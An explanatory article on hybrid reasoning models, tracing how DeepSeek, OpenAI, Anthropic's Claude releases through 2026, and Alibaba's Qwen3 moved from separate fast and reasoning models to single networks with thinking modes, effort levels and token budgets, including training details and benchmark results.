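# Hybrid reasoning models: one network with adjustable thinking effort instead of routing between separate models

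## Fast models, reasoning models and the choice between them

A hybrid reasoning model is a single trained language model that can either answer a request at once, in non-thinking mode, or write out intermediate steps first, in thinking mode. The industry calls this writing "thinking", and customers pay for its tokens, the units of text it consists of, like any other output. At the start of 2025, developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek still offered a fast model for everyday requests and a separate, slow "reasoning model" for hard ones, and left users to choose. During that year, several developers trained one network to do both jobs and added a setting for how long it thinks. This is a case of consolidation, in which one network takes over the work of several separately trained models.

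### How developers train a model to reason

A language model writes text one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. Each token depends on the text so far and on the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Two models count as separate when their weights differ. DeepSeek-V3, a fast model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*).

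Pre-training on a large body of text (14.8 trillion tokens for V3) produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage but follows instructions unreliably. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model's weights to make a usable product. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers until it tends to write similar answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a fixed rule or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

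Reasoning models come out of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Guo and colleagues describe a very plain version of it, an experimental model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They took V3's base model and had it write 16 attempts at each question. A rule rewarded an attempt for a correct final answer and for keeping its reasoning between two markers. From the rewards they computed an "advantage" for each attempt:

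A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 rewards. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the right attempts have an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The update then makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. The reward did not depend on length, but the answers grew steadily longer during training, and accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

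### Why written steps help, and what they cost

One problem in Guo and colleagues' paper shows what the extra text is for. The task is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. Squaring twice gives x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0, which has four real roots that add up to zero. But squaring can introduce false solutions, and only one of the four roots, x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, satisfies the original equation. That root is therefore the answer, and it equals 1 when a = 3. A model that has to answer after a line or two can easily answer zero, the sum of all four. In the printed transcript, an intermediate version of R1-Zero reaches the fourth-degree equation, continues for a while, writes "Wait, wait", and goes back to the beginning to check its steps.

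The network uses roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so a longer passage means more computation on the problem. Each token also depends on all the text before it, so later steps can use, test or discard earlier results. Users of earlier models could get some of this benefit by adding "let's think step by step" to a request. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results*, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, applies the same idea both in training and when it answers.

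Could sheer volume of text do the job instead? Guo and colleagues compared R1, the finished reasoning model that followed R1-Zero, with GPT-4o, OpenAI's fast model of the time, on 366 problems from competitions held in 2024. GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens per problem and solved 24.7 per cent. R1 wrote 8,793 thinking tokens and solved 61.8 per cent. When they let GPT-4o answer each problem 16 times and took the most common answer, it used more tokens in all than R1 did, and its score hardly moved. Their explanation is that independent attempts do not build on each other, so a model that cannot correct itself keeps sampling the same wrong solutions. (Voting does help a model that already reasons: across 64 attempts it lifted R1 from 79.8 to 86.7 per cent on the 2024 AIME.)

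R1 and GPT-4o differ in much besides the length of their answers, so comparing them does not show how much the length itself contributes. V3 is a fairer comparison because it was trained from the same base model as R1. It scored 39.2 per cent on the 2024 AIME against R1's 79.8, but the two models still differ in training as well as answer length. The cleanest evidence comes from giving a single model more or less time. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plots o1's AIME accuracy against the computing it used while answering, and accuracy rises smoothly. The computing axis is logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplies the amount of computing used.

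Customers pay for reasoning tokens. VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* gives the price of a million output tokens as $60 for o1 and $2.19 for R1. SiliconANGLE (2024) put o1's price at $60 per 750,000 words, almost four times that of GPT-4o. At these rates, a reasoning passage of 8,793 tokens costs about 53 cents with o1 and 2 cents with R1, not counting the answer. Reasoning also makes users wait. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison relayed an example in which an early version of o1 spent ten seconds on the prompt "How many words are in your response to this prompt?"

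For many requests, the more expensive reasoning model is little better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, V3 scored 88.5 per cent and R1 90.8. V3 was slightly better at following format instructions, scoring 86.1 per cent on IF-Eval against R1's 83.3. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1 "overthinks" some simple questions.

### How the menu came about

OpenAI began separating reasoning models from fast ones on 12 September 2024, when it released a preview of o1. In its own tests, the full o1 scored 74.4 per cent on the 2024 AIME and GPT-4o scored 9.3 (12 in the running text of OpenAI's post), but on MMLU the gap was only 90.8 to 88.0. Human raters comparing anonymised answers preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks.

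OpenAI kept GPT-4o when it launched the preview of its new reasoning series. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2024) wrote that GPT-4o would be more capable for many common cases in the near term, and that the GPT series would continue alongside the new one. The preview could not yet browse the web or accept files. Subscribers had to select it in the model picker and could send it 30 messages a week. OpenAI was already planning a router at launch, saying it was working on having ChatGPT choose the right model for a prompt automatically.

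DeepSeek divided its models in the same way four months later. On 20 January 2025 it released R1 as a separate model, which programmers had to request by the name deepseek-reasoner and which appeared on the company's chat site as "DeepThink" (DeepSeek, 2025). According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, R1 has the same architecture as V3. The two models differed only in their post-training, and even that overlapped, since Guo and colleagues reused non-reasoning examples from V3's fine-tuning when they trained R1. These similarities made the two models obvious candidates for merging.

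Meanwhile, choosing between OpenAI's models became harder. On 31 January 2025, OpenAI added o3-mini, a smaller and faster reasoning model, along with an o3-mini-high option for paying users (OpenAI, 2025). It kept o1 as the reasoning model with broader general knowledge. A developer with a photographed geometry problem had to know to use o1, because o3-mini did not handle images.

On 12 February Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that users would no longer have to choose between models. "We hate the model picker as much as you do," he wrote (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said GPT-4.5 would be the company's last model without a chain of thought (written-out reasoning). After that, a top goal was to unify the o-series and the GPT series by creating systems that "know when to think for a long time or not". The critic Gary Marcus called the announcement an attempt to put a good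 face on "what looks like a major retreat", because scaling up data and computing alone had not produced GPT-5 (quoted in Nolan, 2025).

Altman described GPT-5 as "a system that integrates a lot of our technology", which could mean one network or several networks under one name. OpenAI later built GPT-5 around a router. By then, Anthropic had taken the other approach with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude 3.7 Sonnet hybrid AI model* describes as one model with both direct answers and extended thinking.

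### Four designs

Developers have four ways to match the amount of thinking to a request. The question "What is the capital of Australia?" and the equation with the nested square roots show how the four ways differ.

When the fast model and the reasoning model are separate options in a menu, the user has to choose one for each question. Someone who wants the capital can leave the menu on the fast model and read "Canberra" almost at once. For the equation, the same person has to open the menu, pick the reasoning model and wait. If they forget to switch, the fast model may get the equation wrong, or the reasoning model will waste time and tokens on the capital. The developer also has to train and run two sets of weights.

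A router is a component that reads each request and sends it to one of several separate models, so the user doesn't have to choose. Here it would send the question about Australia's capital to the fast model and the equation to the reasoning model. The system still keeps both sets of weights, and the router must estimate difficulty before any model has attempted the problem. The equation takes up one line, hardly more than the question about Australia. If the router mistakes it for quick algebra, the user gets the fast model's answer and may never learn that a better one was available.

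One network with a user setting removes the need for a second set of weights, but the user still has to choose, as with the menu. Both requests go to the same model, and the user selects non-thinking mode for the capital and thinking mode for the equation. The user can also set a thinking budget, which caps the number of tokens the model may use for thinking. Setting the cap takes some judgement, because a budget of 2,000 tokens would cut most thinking passages short on problems like those where R1 averaged 8,793. For the developer, the difficulty moves into training, where one set of weights has to learn both modes and keep them separate. When training fails to separate them, the result is mode leakage, in which reasoning behaviour appears in the answer even though the user selected non-thinking mode.

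In the remaining design, adaptive thinking, the network determines whether to reason and for how long. It can answer "Canberra" to the question about Australia with no reasoning passage, but produce thousands of tokens before answering the equation. Unlike a router, which has to choose in advance, the network can stop early or continue if a check fails. R1 had part of this ability without any setting for it. It used fewer than 100 tokens on "1+1", fewer than 7,000 on the simpler competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Guo and colleagues suspected that training with explicit token budgets would widen that range. With adaptive thinking, the user gives up some control over cost and has to rely on the network's estimate of what a request needs.

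### Effort levels and a true non-thinking mode

R1 varied the length of its reasoning, but it always reasoned. o1 and o3-mini also always reasoned, although developers could adjust how much. In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) gave developers a parameter that controls how long o1 thinks before answering, and o3-mini followed with three effort levels (low, medium and high). Higher levels use more reasoning tokens and therefore take more time and cost more, according to *Reasoning in High Gear*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, which adds that OpenAI disclosed neither the numbers nor the method.

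The lowest of these levels shortens o3-mini's reasoning but does not turn it off, so a developer who sends the question about Australia at low effort is still using a model built to reason before it answers. On the AIME, o3-mini at low effort performed about as well as o1-mini, the small reasoning model it replaced, and The Decoder quotes OpenAI describing the setting as "fast at advanced reasoning".

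In a true non-thinking mode, the model writes no reasoning passage, and the developer has trained it to answer well without one. Effort levels require a network that can vary how long it reasons. A network is a hybrid reasoning model only if it has learned to respond in both a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode.

Product menus don't reliably show whether a customer is choosing a different model or changing the effort level of the same one. The entry o3-mini-high looked like another model but was o3-mini at a higher effort level. OpenAI's "Reason" button for free users switched them from their usual model to o3-mini, although it looked like a setting. DeepThink likewise switched users from V3 to R1. Two options are different models if their weights differ, and with closed models outsiders mostly depend on the developer to tell them whether they do.

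The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each performing a bounded task for a client. If developers keep finding that one network can replace two, that looks like evidence against such a future, unless services that share a network still count as separate because they perform different tasks.

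## Claude: from a token budget to thinking that cannot be switched off

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, twelve days after Altman promised to unify OpenAI's two series. The launch announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025), argues that because people use a single brain for both quick responses and deep reflection, reasoning should be an ability of every frontier model (the most capable models of their time) rather than a separate model. This analogy doesn't show how best to train a network. Anthropic also made the more practical argument that a single model is easier to use.

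Users turned on "extended thinking", Anthropic's name for thinking mode, with a toggle. Anthropic says in *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) that the toggle gives "the very same model" more time and does not switch to another one. Anthropic trained the thinking mode by reinforcement learning, according to the model's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), quoted in *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*. The toggle worked through a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. According to the card, this prompt stated the maximum number of thinking tokens.

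Programmers who used Claude through its API, the interface for sending it requests from their own software, could set the maximum number of thinking tokens themselves, up to the model's output limit of 128,000. Both modes cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, with thinking tokens billed as output. A budget of 4,000 tokens therefore limited the cost of thinking to 6 cents per request, and the largest budget limited it to $1.92.

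Claude often used less than its token budget. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* warned developers that this could happen, especially with budgets above 32,000 tokens, and in Anthropic's own tests on the 2024 AIME, Claude generally stopped before reaching the limit. So even in 2025, the model partly determined how long it thought, while the developer decided whether it thought at all and set the maximum.

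### What thinking mode added

In Anthropic's tests, accuracy on mathematics questions rose steadily with each doubling of the thinking tokens, as it had with o1. Anthropic reported the most notable gains in mathematics and science. The gain was small on IF-Eval, the test of format instructions on which R1 did worse than V3. *Anthropic brings ‘extended thinking’ to Claude* (Buntz, 2025) gives scores of 90.8 per cent in standard mode and 93.2 per cent in thinking mode. Both scores come from the same weights, unlike those for R1 and V3.

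With thinking on, Claude 3.7 solved 61.3 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems in a single attempt and 96.2 per cent of MATH 500, an easier set of mathematics problems. Vals AI (2025), an independent testing company, gave every reasoning model the same token limits and measured 52.7 and 91.6 per cent on its versions of the two tests. Claude 3.7's AIME result seems to have depended heavily on thinking. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, released three months later, scored only 33.9 per cent on the AIME without extended thinking, although the two models' scores may come from different years' exams.

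Some of the best-known scores from the launch of Claude 3.7 required more computing power than its ordinary thinking mode. These included 80.0 per cent on the AIME and 84.8 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. For the GPQA score, Anthropic used the computing power of 256 independent attempts, each with up to 64,000 thinking tokens, and a trained scoring model picked the best. Anthropic did not offer this method to Claude 3.7 customers. Vals AI measured 75.3 per cent on GPQA in ordinary thinking mode.

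The coding results provide even less evidence about the effect of thinking. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in software projects. Anthropic's main result, 63.7 per cent of the 489 tasks that its own systems could run, came from a single attempt without extended thinking. Counting the other 11 tasks as failures lowers it to 62.3 per cent of the full 500. For the higher figure of 70.3 per cent, Anthropic ran several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke existing tests and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. The 6.6-point difference therefore comes from trying more than once.

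Even the single attempts included some written reasoning, because Anthropic gave the model a "planning" tool for writing down its thoughts. This may be one reason thinking mode added little to coding. An agent (a model that works through a task by using software tools) also runs a command, reads the result and tries again, so the task already involves intermediate steps. The results for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 fit this explanation. Anthropic reported the higher-scoring mode for each test, and on SWE-bench Verified that was the mode without extended thinking.

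### The claim to be first

Nous Research, a developer of openly available models, launched a hybrid reasoning model before Claude 3.7, which Anthropic called "the first hybrid reasoning model on the market". Kowatek's *Nous Research launches toggle-on reasoning AI DeepHermes-3* (2025), dated 15 February, nine days before Anthropic's launch, describes one model that could either answer directly or reason at length. To turn reasoning on, the user had to paste in a system prompt that began "You are a deep thinking AI". A member of the team said the training data contained one million answers without a chain of thought and 150,000 with one.

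OSAI Index's *DeepHermes* also dates the model to February 2025 and lists it as a preview built on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Nous Research's *DeepHermes 3* claims only that the model was "one of the first" to unify the two modes. Anthropic's claim is defensible if "on the market" means a finished commercial product, but it is wrong as a claim about the idea or about a working model.

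### From a budget to an effort level

FutureSearch distinguishes token budgets like Claude 3.7's from the effort levels that OpenAI used. Anthropic added effort levels with Claude Opus 4.5, which Keenable's *Claude’s highest reported GPQA score rose 59.4 points in 27 months* (2026) dates to 24 November 2025. The setting began as a test feature and became generally available with the 4.6 models, according to maju-tech's *LLM Reasoning Modes (3/6)* (2026). Developers could combine the two controls on Opus 4.5. An example in LiteLLM's *Anthropic Effort Parameter* sets a budget of 5,000 tokens with medium effort.

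According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the effort setting affects every token the model produces, including its thinking, its answer and its tool calls, which are requests to do things like run a search or edit a file. At lower effort, Claude makes fewer and shorter tool calls, even when thinking is off. This can also affect the quality of its work. In long agent tasks at low effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, leave out a check or stop early.

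On newer models, effort affects the length of the visible answer much less. Anthropic warns that lower effort does not reliably shorten answers on Opus 5 and barely changes their length on Fable 5.2. Developers who want short answers from these models have to ask for them in the prompt. The same effort level can also produce different amounts of thinking on different models. Opus 5.5, for example, tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level.

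Adaptive thinking arrived with Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and developers don't set a token budget when they use it. The effort level affects how readily the model starts to think. According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort, almost always thinks at high effort, and always thinks at the two highest levels, "xhigh" and "max".

Anthropic recommends adaptive thinking for applications that receive both trivial and difficult requests, and for long agent tasks where some steps need more thinking than others. One fixed budget cannot suit both the question about Australia's capital and the equation with the nested roots. *Adaptive thinking*, in the documentation for Amazon's cloud service AWS, claims that the method "reliably drives better performance" than a fixed budget, but gives no measurements.

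The claim is plausible, though the improvement may be smaller than it sounds, because Claude 3.7 already stopped early on problems that did not need its full budget. Adaptive thinking added the ability to skip the thinking passage entirely, continue past the point where a budget would have stopped it, and think between tool calls without extra configuration.

Comparisons between releases cannot show how much these changes help. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Opus 4.6 took first place on a general index of model performance with adaptive thinking, but did worse than Opus 4.5 on tests of instruction following, hallucination and reasoning over long texts. The two models differ in training as well as controls.

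Anthropic also deprecated the token budget with Opus 4.6, so it still worked but would be removed in a later release. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 ten weeks later, on 16 April 2026, and its API rejects any request that sets a budget.

### Complaints that Claude thought too little

In the spring of 2026, users complained for about six weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. The first came on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 at high effort sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's internal tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks.

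Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a more visible effort selector, but most people stayed on the medium default. On 7 April, Anthropic reversed the change, which it called "the wrong tradeoff", because users preferred to start with more intelligence and lower the effort themselves for simple jobs.

The second change, introduced on 26 March, was meant to make Claude Code delete old thinking passages once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting them at every later turn, leaving Claude with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April. The third change, in place from 16 to 20 April, was an instruction to keep answers short, which reduced the score on one evaluation by 3 per cent.

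InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the weights and the API stayed the same throughout. Simon Willison, who does not work for Anthropic, accepted the company's diagnosis in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), concluding that the complaints had real causes but that the models were not to blame. Still, the diagnosis rests mainly on Anthropic's own investigation, and the company admits that its internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

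The episode shows how much the default effort setting matters when one network covers the whole range from quick to slow. When fast and slow models are separate, users can see from the name which one they have. Here, the same model name gave noticeably different results after the setting changed, and most users did not change it back. The episode provides little evidence about whether Claude is good at judging how much thinking a task needs, because the tool had set it to a lower effort level.

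### The off switch disappears

Up to Claude Opus 4.8, Opus models thought only when the developer asked for it. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, was the first exception, and its thinking could not be turned off. In June Anthropic applied the same rule to Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, the API returns an error if a request to these models tries to disable thinking at any effort level. Opus 5 followed in July with thinking on by default, but developers could still turn it off at high effort or below. With Opus 5.5, which Reuters reported on 22 September, they could no longer turn it off at any level.

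The table shows how the API treats the main releases, according to Anthropic's *Thinking* and the company's effort documentation.

| Model | Release | If the request does not mention thinking | Token budget | Can the developer turn thinking off? | Default effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | Off | Accepted | Yes | No effort setting |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Off | Accepted | Yes | High |
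| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Off | Accepted, deprecated | Yes | High |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | Off | Error | Yes | High |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Adaptive | Error | No | High |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Adaptive | Error | At high effort or below | High |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Adaptive | Error | No | Medium |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | Adaptive | Error | Only thinking before the answer, at high effort or below | High |
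| Claude Haiku 5.5 | By December 2026 | Adaptive | Error | At high effort or below | Medium |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December 2026 | Adaptive | Error | No | High |

Sonnet 5.5 rejects the old command to disable thinking but accepts an unusual intermediate setting, "between_tools", which stops the model from thinking before it answers. The model can still write short progress notes between tool calls.

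Claude app users have fewer options than programmers. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* listed six models on which app users cannot turn thinking off, including Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5. On all three, programmers can still turn off at least the thinking that comes before an answer.

Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort, although Anthropic decided in the spring that medium had been the wrong default for Claude Code. Opus 5.5 thinks more at a given level than Opus 5 did, so its medium may be closer to the older model's high than the name suggests. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* tells developers to test the levels again on their own tasks.

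### What developers lost

Developers can no longer limit the cost of thinking separately. With Claude 3.7, they could cap thinking at 4,000 tokens, for example, and leave the answer as much room as it needed. Anthropic now offers two ways to control the cost of a request: an effort setting, which does not guarantee a particular number of tokens, and a hard limit on total output, which includes both thinking and the answer. If the model thinks for a long time, it can reach the limit before finishing the answer, and the customer still pays for the incomplete reply. The limit applies to each request separately, so it does not cap the total cost of a task with many tool calls.

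The change of default can raise costs even if a developer changes only the model's name in their code. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, an application that ran without thinking on Opus 4.8 may produce more output tokens per request on Opus 5. The developer can restore the old behaviour on Opus 5 by disabling thinking. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic advises lowering the effort instead, but Claude still thinks about sufficiently difficult problems even at low effort. Thinking may therefore still occasionally delay an answer in applications that need every answer to start immediately, such as spoken conversation.

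Developers also see less of the thinking they pay for. Claude 3.7 showed its raw thinking, an experiment that Anthropic said it would review for later models. Current models return no thinking text by default, and at most a summary written by a different model. Anthropic says this helps prevent misuse. It bills for all the thinking tokens in either case. In a sample response in its documentation, 312 of the 348 output tokens are thinking.

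Non-thinking mode had problems by the time Anthropic removed it from Opus. With thinking off, Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text, so the tool never runs, or puts internal formatting tags in its visible answer. Haiku 5.5 can skip a necessary tool call when the developer has asked for structured output. These faults may have been one reason to drop the mode, since a company that keeps two modes has to train and test both.

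### Is Claude still a hybrid?

Claude 3.7 was clearly a hybrid reasoning model, and so are Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 when developers use them through the API. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are harder to classify because users can no longer turn thinking off.

These models can answer without thinking even though their thinking is "always on". Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 determines when to think as well as how much, and Anthropic's general account of adaptive thinking allows a direct answer, with no thinking passage, to a simple factual question. R1, by contrast, wrote a reasoning passage even for "1+1". A model that can answer well without such a passage must have learned to do so, and this is the core of what made Claude 3.7 a hybrid.

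The newer models could also reasonably be called reasoning models that have learned to be brief. They always think at the two highest effort levels and almost always at high effort, but their thinking can be very short. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the displayed summary of its thinking contains only the name of a method, three lines of division and the result, 21. Thinking of that length costs a customer almost nothing extra. If most easy questions get such short thinking, non-thinking mode has largely disappeared from use, even if the weights could still support it.

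Which description fits better depends on how often these models skip thinking, which developers can measure because the API reports the number of thinking tokens in each response. At high effort, the models probably skip it rarely, and a model that rarely skips it behaves like o3-mini, which has an effort setting but no real alternative to reasoning. If they often skip it at low effort, the network can still answer both ways, and Anthropic has left the choice to the model. In either case, Anthropic has not gone back to offering separate fast and reasoning models. It still has four tiers, from Haiku to Fable, but each uses one network for both quick answers and long reasoning.

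## Qwen3: two modes trained into one network

Anthropic has not published how it trained Claude's two modes, but the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba described its own method in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The� report came out in May 2025, after the models were released at the end of April. Qwen3 is a family of eight models that anyone can download, with between 0.6 billion and 235 billion weights. All eight work in both thinking and non-thinking mode. Until then, developers who wanted both kinds of answer from Qwen had to switch between Qwen2.5, a chat model, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. The team wanted to give developers control over reasoning and spare them the cost and complexity of running two models.

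Two of the eight, the 235-billion-weight flagship and a 32-billion-weight model, went through four stages of post-training. The team first built a reasoning model, then added the non-thinking mode. The six smaller models learned from the two large ones instead, which took less compute.

### Building the reasoning model

The first stage, which the team calls a cold start, is supervised fine-tuning on long written-out solutions. The team collected problems in mathematics, programming, logic and science, each with a verified answer or tests for checking a program. With help from an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the team then removed problems whose answers were hard to verify. It also removed problems the older model could solve without reasoning, because they might have taught the new model to rely on guessing.

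QwQ-32B generated several solutions to each remaining problem, and human annotators assessed its answers where it kept failing. The team discarded solutions that reached a wrong answer, repeated themselves, relied on guesswork, mixed languages or gave a summary that did not match the reasoning. Qwen3 therefore first learned to reason by imitating QwQ-32B, the separate reasoning model it was meant to replace. The team kept this stage short because it wanted the model to learn basic reasoning patterns and left reinforcement learning to improve its accuracy.

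For the reinforcement learning, the team used only 3,995 problems, each paired with a way of checking the answer. The problems had to be new to the model, spread over many fields, and as hard as possible while still within the model's reach. They had to be within reach because the training method, which DeepSeek also used for R1, teaches the model nothing when every attempt at a problem fails and all the rewards are equal. Over 170 training steps, the flagship's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1 to 85.1 per cent. At this point Qwen had a reasoning model much like R1, with no non-thinking mode.

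### Thinking mode fusion

The team calls the next stage thinking mode fusion. It is another round of supervised fine-tuning, this time on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning.

The model generated the thinking examples itself by solving the cold-start problems again, and the team kept the solutions that passed its checks. Training a model on its own good answers changes it less than training it on answers from another source, so the team chose this method to keep the extra fine-tuning from damaging the reasoning ability it had just trained.

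The non-thinking examples covered a much wider range: programming, mathematics, following instructions, translation, creative writing, question answering and role-playing. The team checked the quality of the answers with automatically generated checklists and added more translation tasks to help with languages for which little text exists. The technical report does not specify who or what wrote these answers. Qwen's launch post attributes the data for fusion to the reasoning model from the previous stage, but the more detailed technical report attributes only the thinking examples to that model.

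The Qwen team also did not publish the proportions of its mixture, although Nous Research had done so for DeepHermes. Other developers have used simpler mixtures. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the American chip company Nvidia deleted the reasoning from a random 10 per cent of its ordinary training examples, which was enough to give the model an on/off switch for reasoning.

The model learns which mode to use from the format of its training examples. In a thinking example, the user's request can end with the flag "/think", and the reply opens with a block of reasoning between two markers, followed by the answer. The team left the flag out of some thinking examples so that the model would think by default. In a non-thinking example, the request carries the flag "/no_think", and the reply has the same two markers with nothing between them before the answer. This keeps the layout of every reply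 the same.

For conversations with several turns, the team also inserted flags at random points in the user's messages and paired them with replies that obeyed the most recent flag. In an example from Qwen's launch post, a user asks how many r's are in "strawberries" and gets a reasoned answer by default. The user then asks the same about "blueberries" with "/no_think" and gets a direct answer. When the user replies "Really? /think", the model reasons again.

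Developers also have a more reliable control, a setting named enable_thinking. If a developer turns it off, the software writes the empty thinking block at the start of the reply, so the model starts on the answer. A flag is less reliable because the model has to produce the empty block itself and sometimes fails to. Even the setting controls only the block, and *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that hybrid models only partially suppress their reasoning in non-thinking mode.

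### A budget enforced by interruption

Qwen3 also accepts a thinking budget, but it works differently from Claude 3.7's. Anthropic put the limit in the system prompt, so Claude had it from the start. With Qwen3, the surrounding software counts the thinking tokens and interrupts the model when it reaches the limit. The software then inserts a statement, written as if by the model, that the solution must now follow directly from the thinking so far. The statement begins "Considering the limited time by the user". The software then adds the marker that closes the thinking block, and the model writes its answer.

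Suppose a user gives Qwen3 the equation with the nested square roots and a budget of 2,000 tokens. When the budget runs out, the model may have found all four roots of the fourth-degree equation but not tested them in the original equation. It then has to answer with what it has, and may well answer zero. With a larger budget, it could have discarded the three false solutions.

According to the technical report, the team never trained the model to answer from partial reasoning. This ability "emerges naturally" from fusion, because a model that can answer after a full reasoning passage and after an empty one can also handle the cases in between. The team tested the flagship with different thinking budgets on four sets of problems in mathematics, programming and science, and its scores rose smoothly as the budget grew.

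These curves are good evidence that the budget works, but weaker evidence that fusion is the reason, because the team did not run the same test on the reasoning model before fusion. Researchers had already interrupted models without relying on fusion. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes a technique from Muennighoff and colleagues that stops the reasoning at a limit, closes the block, and starts the answer with "Final Answer:". *Mid-Think* (2026) measured how accuracy changes when only part of the reasoning remains, on three Qwen3 models and on a small R1-descended model that has only a thinking mode. A model can evidently answer from unfinished reasoning without having learned a non-thinking mode, although fusion may help it do so well.

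Nvidia's experience suggests that models do not always acquire this ability without specific training. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) compares the model before and after training on shortened reasoning. Before this training, the model often made up for an interruption by writing a longer answer, which defeats the purpose of a budget. It also sometimes kept thinking after the software had closed the thinking block, then closed the block again. Both faults disappeared once the training data included examples with truncated reasoning. Nvidia used the same method for Nemotron 3 Nano, shortening 3 per cent of the reasoning passages.

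Qwen's inserted sentence may explain part of the difference, since it includes a reason for stopping, while Nvidia describes inserting only the closing marker. But the Qwen team published accuracy curves and no figures for answer length after an interruption, so its report doesn't show whether Qwen3 has the same faults.

### General reinforcement learning

In the final stage, the team used reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of everyday task, including following instructions, using tools and answering open-ended questions. They scored replies with fixed rules where the task allowed it. For other tasks, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared the reply with a reference answer, or, if there was none, a model trained on human preferences scored the reply.

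General reinforcement learning rewarded the model for obeying the flags, among other abilities. The team measured this with its own test, ThinkFollow, which inserts "/think" and "/no_think" at random into conversations. Qwen3-32B scored 88.7 after fusion and 98.9 after general reinforcement learning. If the score is the percentage of correct switches, the failure rate fell from about one in nine to about one in ninety. The supervised examples alone had therefore not made the switch dependable enough for a product. ThinkFollow measures whether the model enters the right mode, not whether it keeps reasoning out of its direct answers.

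### What the later stages cost

The team also tested Qwen3-32B after each stage, so the results show how thinking mode changed as the model learned other tasks. The table gives the thinking-mode scores from the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems. CounterFactQA and ToolUse are Qwen's own tests, and CounterFactQA consists of questions with false premises that the model should notice.

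| Test | After reasoning training | After fusion | After general reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (a corrected MMLU) | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| IF-Eval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| CounterFactQA | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

The model became slightly worse at competition mathematics and programming, and much better at following instructions, noticing false premises and using tools. Its scores on GPQA and MMLU-Redux, which test scientific and general knowledge, changed by no more than half a point. It lost 2.4 points on the AIME and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench, and gained 12 on IF-Eval and 22 on ToolUse. The AIME has 30 problems and the team averaged scores over 64 attempts at each, so the model lost about 46 correct attempts out of 1,920. The team published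 no margins of error, but the AIME and LiveCodeBench scores both fell at both stages, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation.

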